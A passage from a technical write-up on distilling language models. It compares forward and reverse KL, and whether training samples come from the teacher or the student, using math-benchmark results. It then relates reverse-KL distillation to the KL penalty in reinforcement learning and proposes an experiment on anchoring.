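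DRKL replaces the factor 1 − q with a constant, so errors among the other tokens no longer raise the probability of the most likely one. It gave the best average score for every student, but it raised distinct-2, a measure of variety, only from 0.60 to 0.62. Removing this effect therefore left most of the difference in variety between forward and reverse KL.

#### Source and direction in mathematics

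Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, varied the source of samples as well as the direction. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, with an eight-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The table gives their results as an equally weighted average over four mathematics tests, with eight attempts at each problem.

| Divergence | Share of text by the student | Average accuracy | pass@8 |
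|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, plus a likelihood loss | 0 | 28.8% | 47.7% |
| Forward KL | 0.5 | 27.6% | 43.0% |
| Forward KL | 0.8 | 28.3% | 44.4% |
| Forward KL | 1 | 30.0% | 47.3% |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 30.4% | 47.9% |
| Reverse KL, with forward KL at uncertain tokens | 1 | 31.7% | 50.7% |

With forward KL throughout, raising the student's share of the text from half to all added 2.3 points of accuracy and 4.3 points of pass@8. Switching from forward to reverse KL on the student's own text added only 0.4 and 0.6 points, respectively. On this task, the source of the samples seems to matter more than the direction of the KL.

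The first row complicates that conclusion. Training entirely on the teacher's text gave a higher pass@8 than either mixture, and about the same as training entirely on the student's. However, that run used different software and an additional loss, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The comparison of directions also changed how the divergence was estimated. The reverse-KL version used only the token that the student had sampled, while the forward-KL version seems to have used the teacher's probabilities for several tokens. On two of the tests, the directions differ by a single problem, worth 3.3 points of pass@8, with forward KL ahead on one test and reverse KL on the other.

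The last row is the method that Jin and colleagues propose. It trains the student with reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL wherever the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens. They add forward KL because, they say, reverse KL removes this uncertainty. Tokens at points of high uncertainty (an entropy of at least 1) made up 18.5% of the teacher's text, compared with 6.8% of the text from a student trained with reverse KL.

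They also report that reverse KL makes training unstable when the teacher is uncertain. In a toy model with 80 tokens, the student's most likely token changed 84 times with an uncertain teacher and 7 times with a confident one. But each step used a single sample and adjusted only the sampled token, so the instability could come from noise in the estimate, which computing reverse KL exactly over all 80 tokens would remove.

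It is less clear that forward KL has to be selective. When Jin and colleagues added it at every token, average accuracy was 30.2%, lower than with the selective version, but pass@8 was slightly higher at 51.1%. Adding an entropy bonus to reverse KL instead also gave an average accuracy of 30.2%, with a pass@8 of 49.4%, so keeping the student's choices spread out produced about half of the gain in pass@8. Zhang and Ba saw something similar with their spreading term. The selective method and the entropy bonus kept overall entropy at a similar level, but the selective method matched the teacher more closely at uncertain tokens. That match matters more than entropy for preserving language, because an entropy bonus does not favour the alternatives that the teacher would use.

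### When a reward is added

Results from on-policy distillation bear directly on the reverse-KL penalty. Jin and colleagues write the reward for each token as

log teacher(token | earlier text) − log student(token | earlier text)

If the teacher is a frozen reference model, the objective of on-policy distillation with reverse KL is the same as the penalty term in reinforcement learning. Penalised training adds a task reward divided by β, so this form of distillation is penalised reinforcement learning with the task reward set to zero.

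The argument about small students applies only partly to policies trained with reinforcement learning. A student usually starts far from its teacher and is too small to copy it exactly, whereas a policy starts as an exact copy of its reference. Forward KL therefore doesn't initially force the policy to spread probability over unlikely tokens. The reward then changes the target, and the policy may be unable to match the new one, as in Dymetman's example with three-token sequences. Reverse KL's advantage for a very small GPT-2 is weak evidence that it is the better anchor.

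The policy's own text is also more useful for learning a task than for anchoring. A student model that trains on its own text gets corrections where it goes wrong, which helps it learn. An anchor has to preserve expressions that the policy has nearly stopped producing, and human text or stored answers from the initial model are a better source of these.

A developer can combine the two sources. The policy can learn the task from fresh answers and rewards, which the forgetting experiments support, while a supervised loss on old text protects language that doesn't appear in those answers. The two probably work best on different prompts. With forward KL, mixing the teacher's text with the student's on the same mathematics problems gave lower accuracy than using the student's text alone, and a supervised anchor on the same prompts as the reward could interfere with learning in a similar way.

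A developer can also change an anchor's direction without changing the text it is applied to. With a frozen reference model, a developer could apply forward or reverse KL at each token of old human writing, or at each token of the policy's own answers. Training one policy with each of the four combinations, on the same reward and at matched strength, would show how much of an anchor's effect comes from direction and how much from the text. The experiments on forgetting and distillation cover parts of this design, but none tests all four combinations with a reward.
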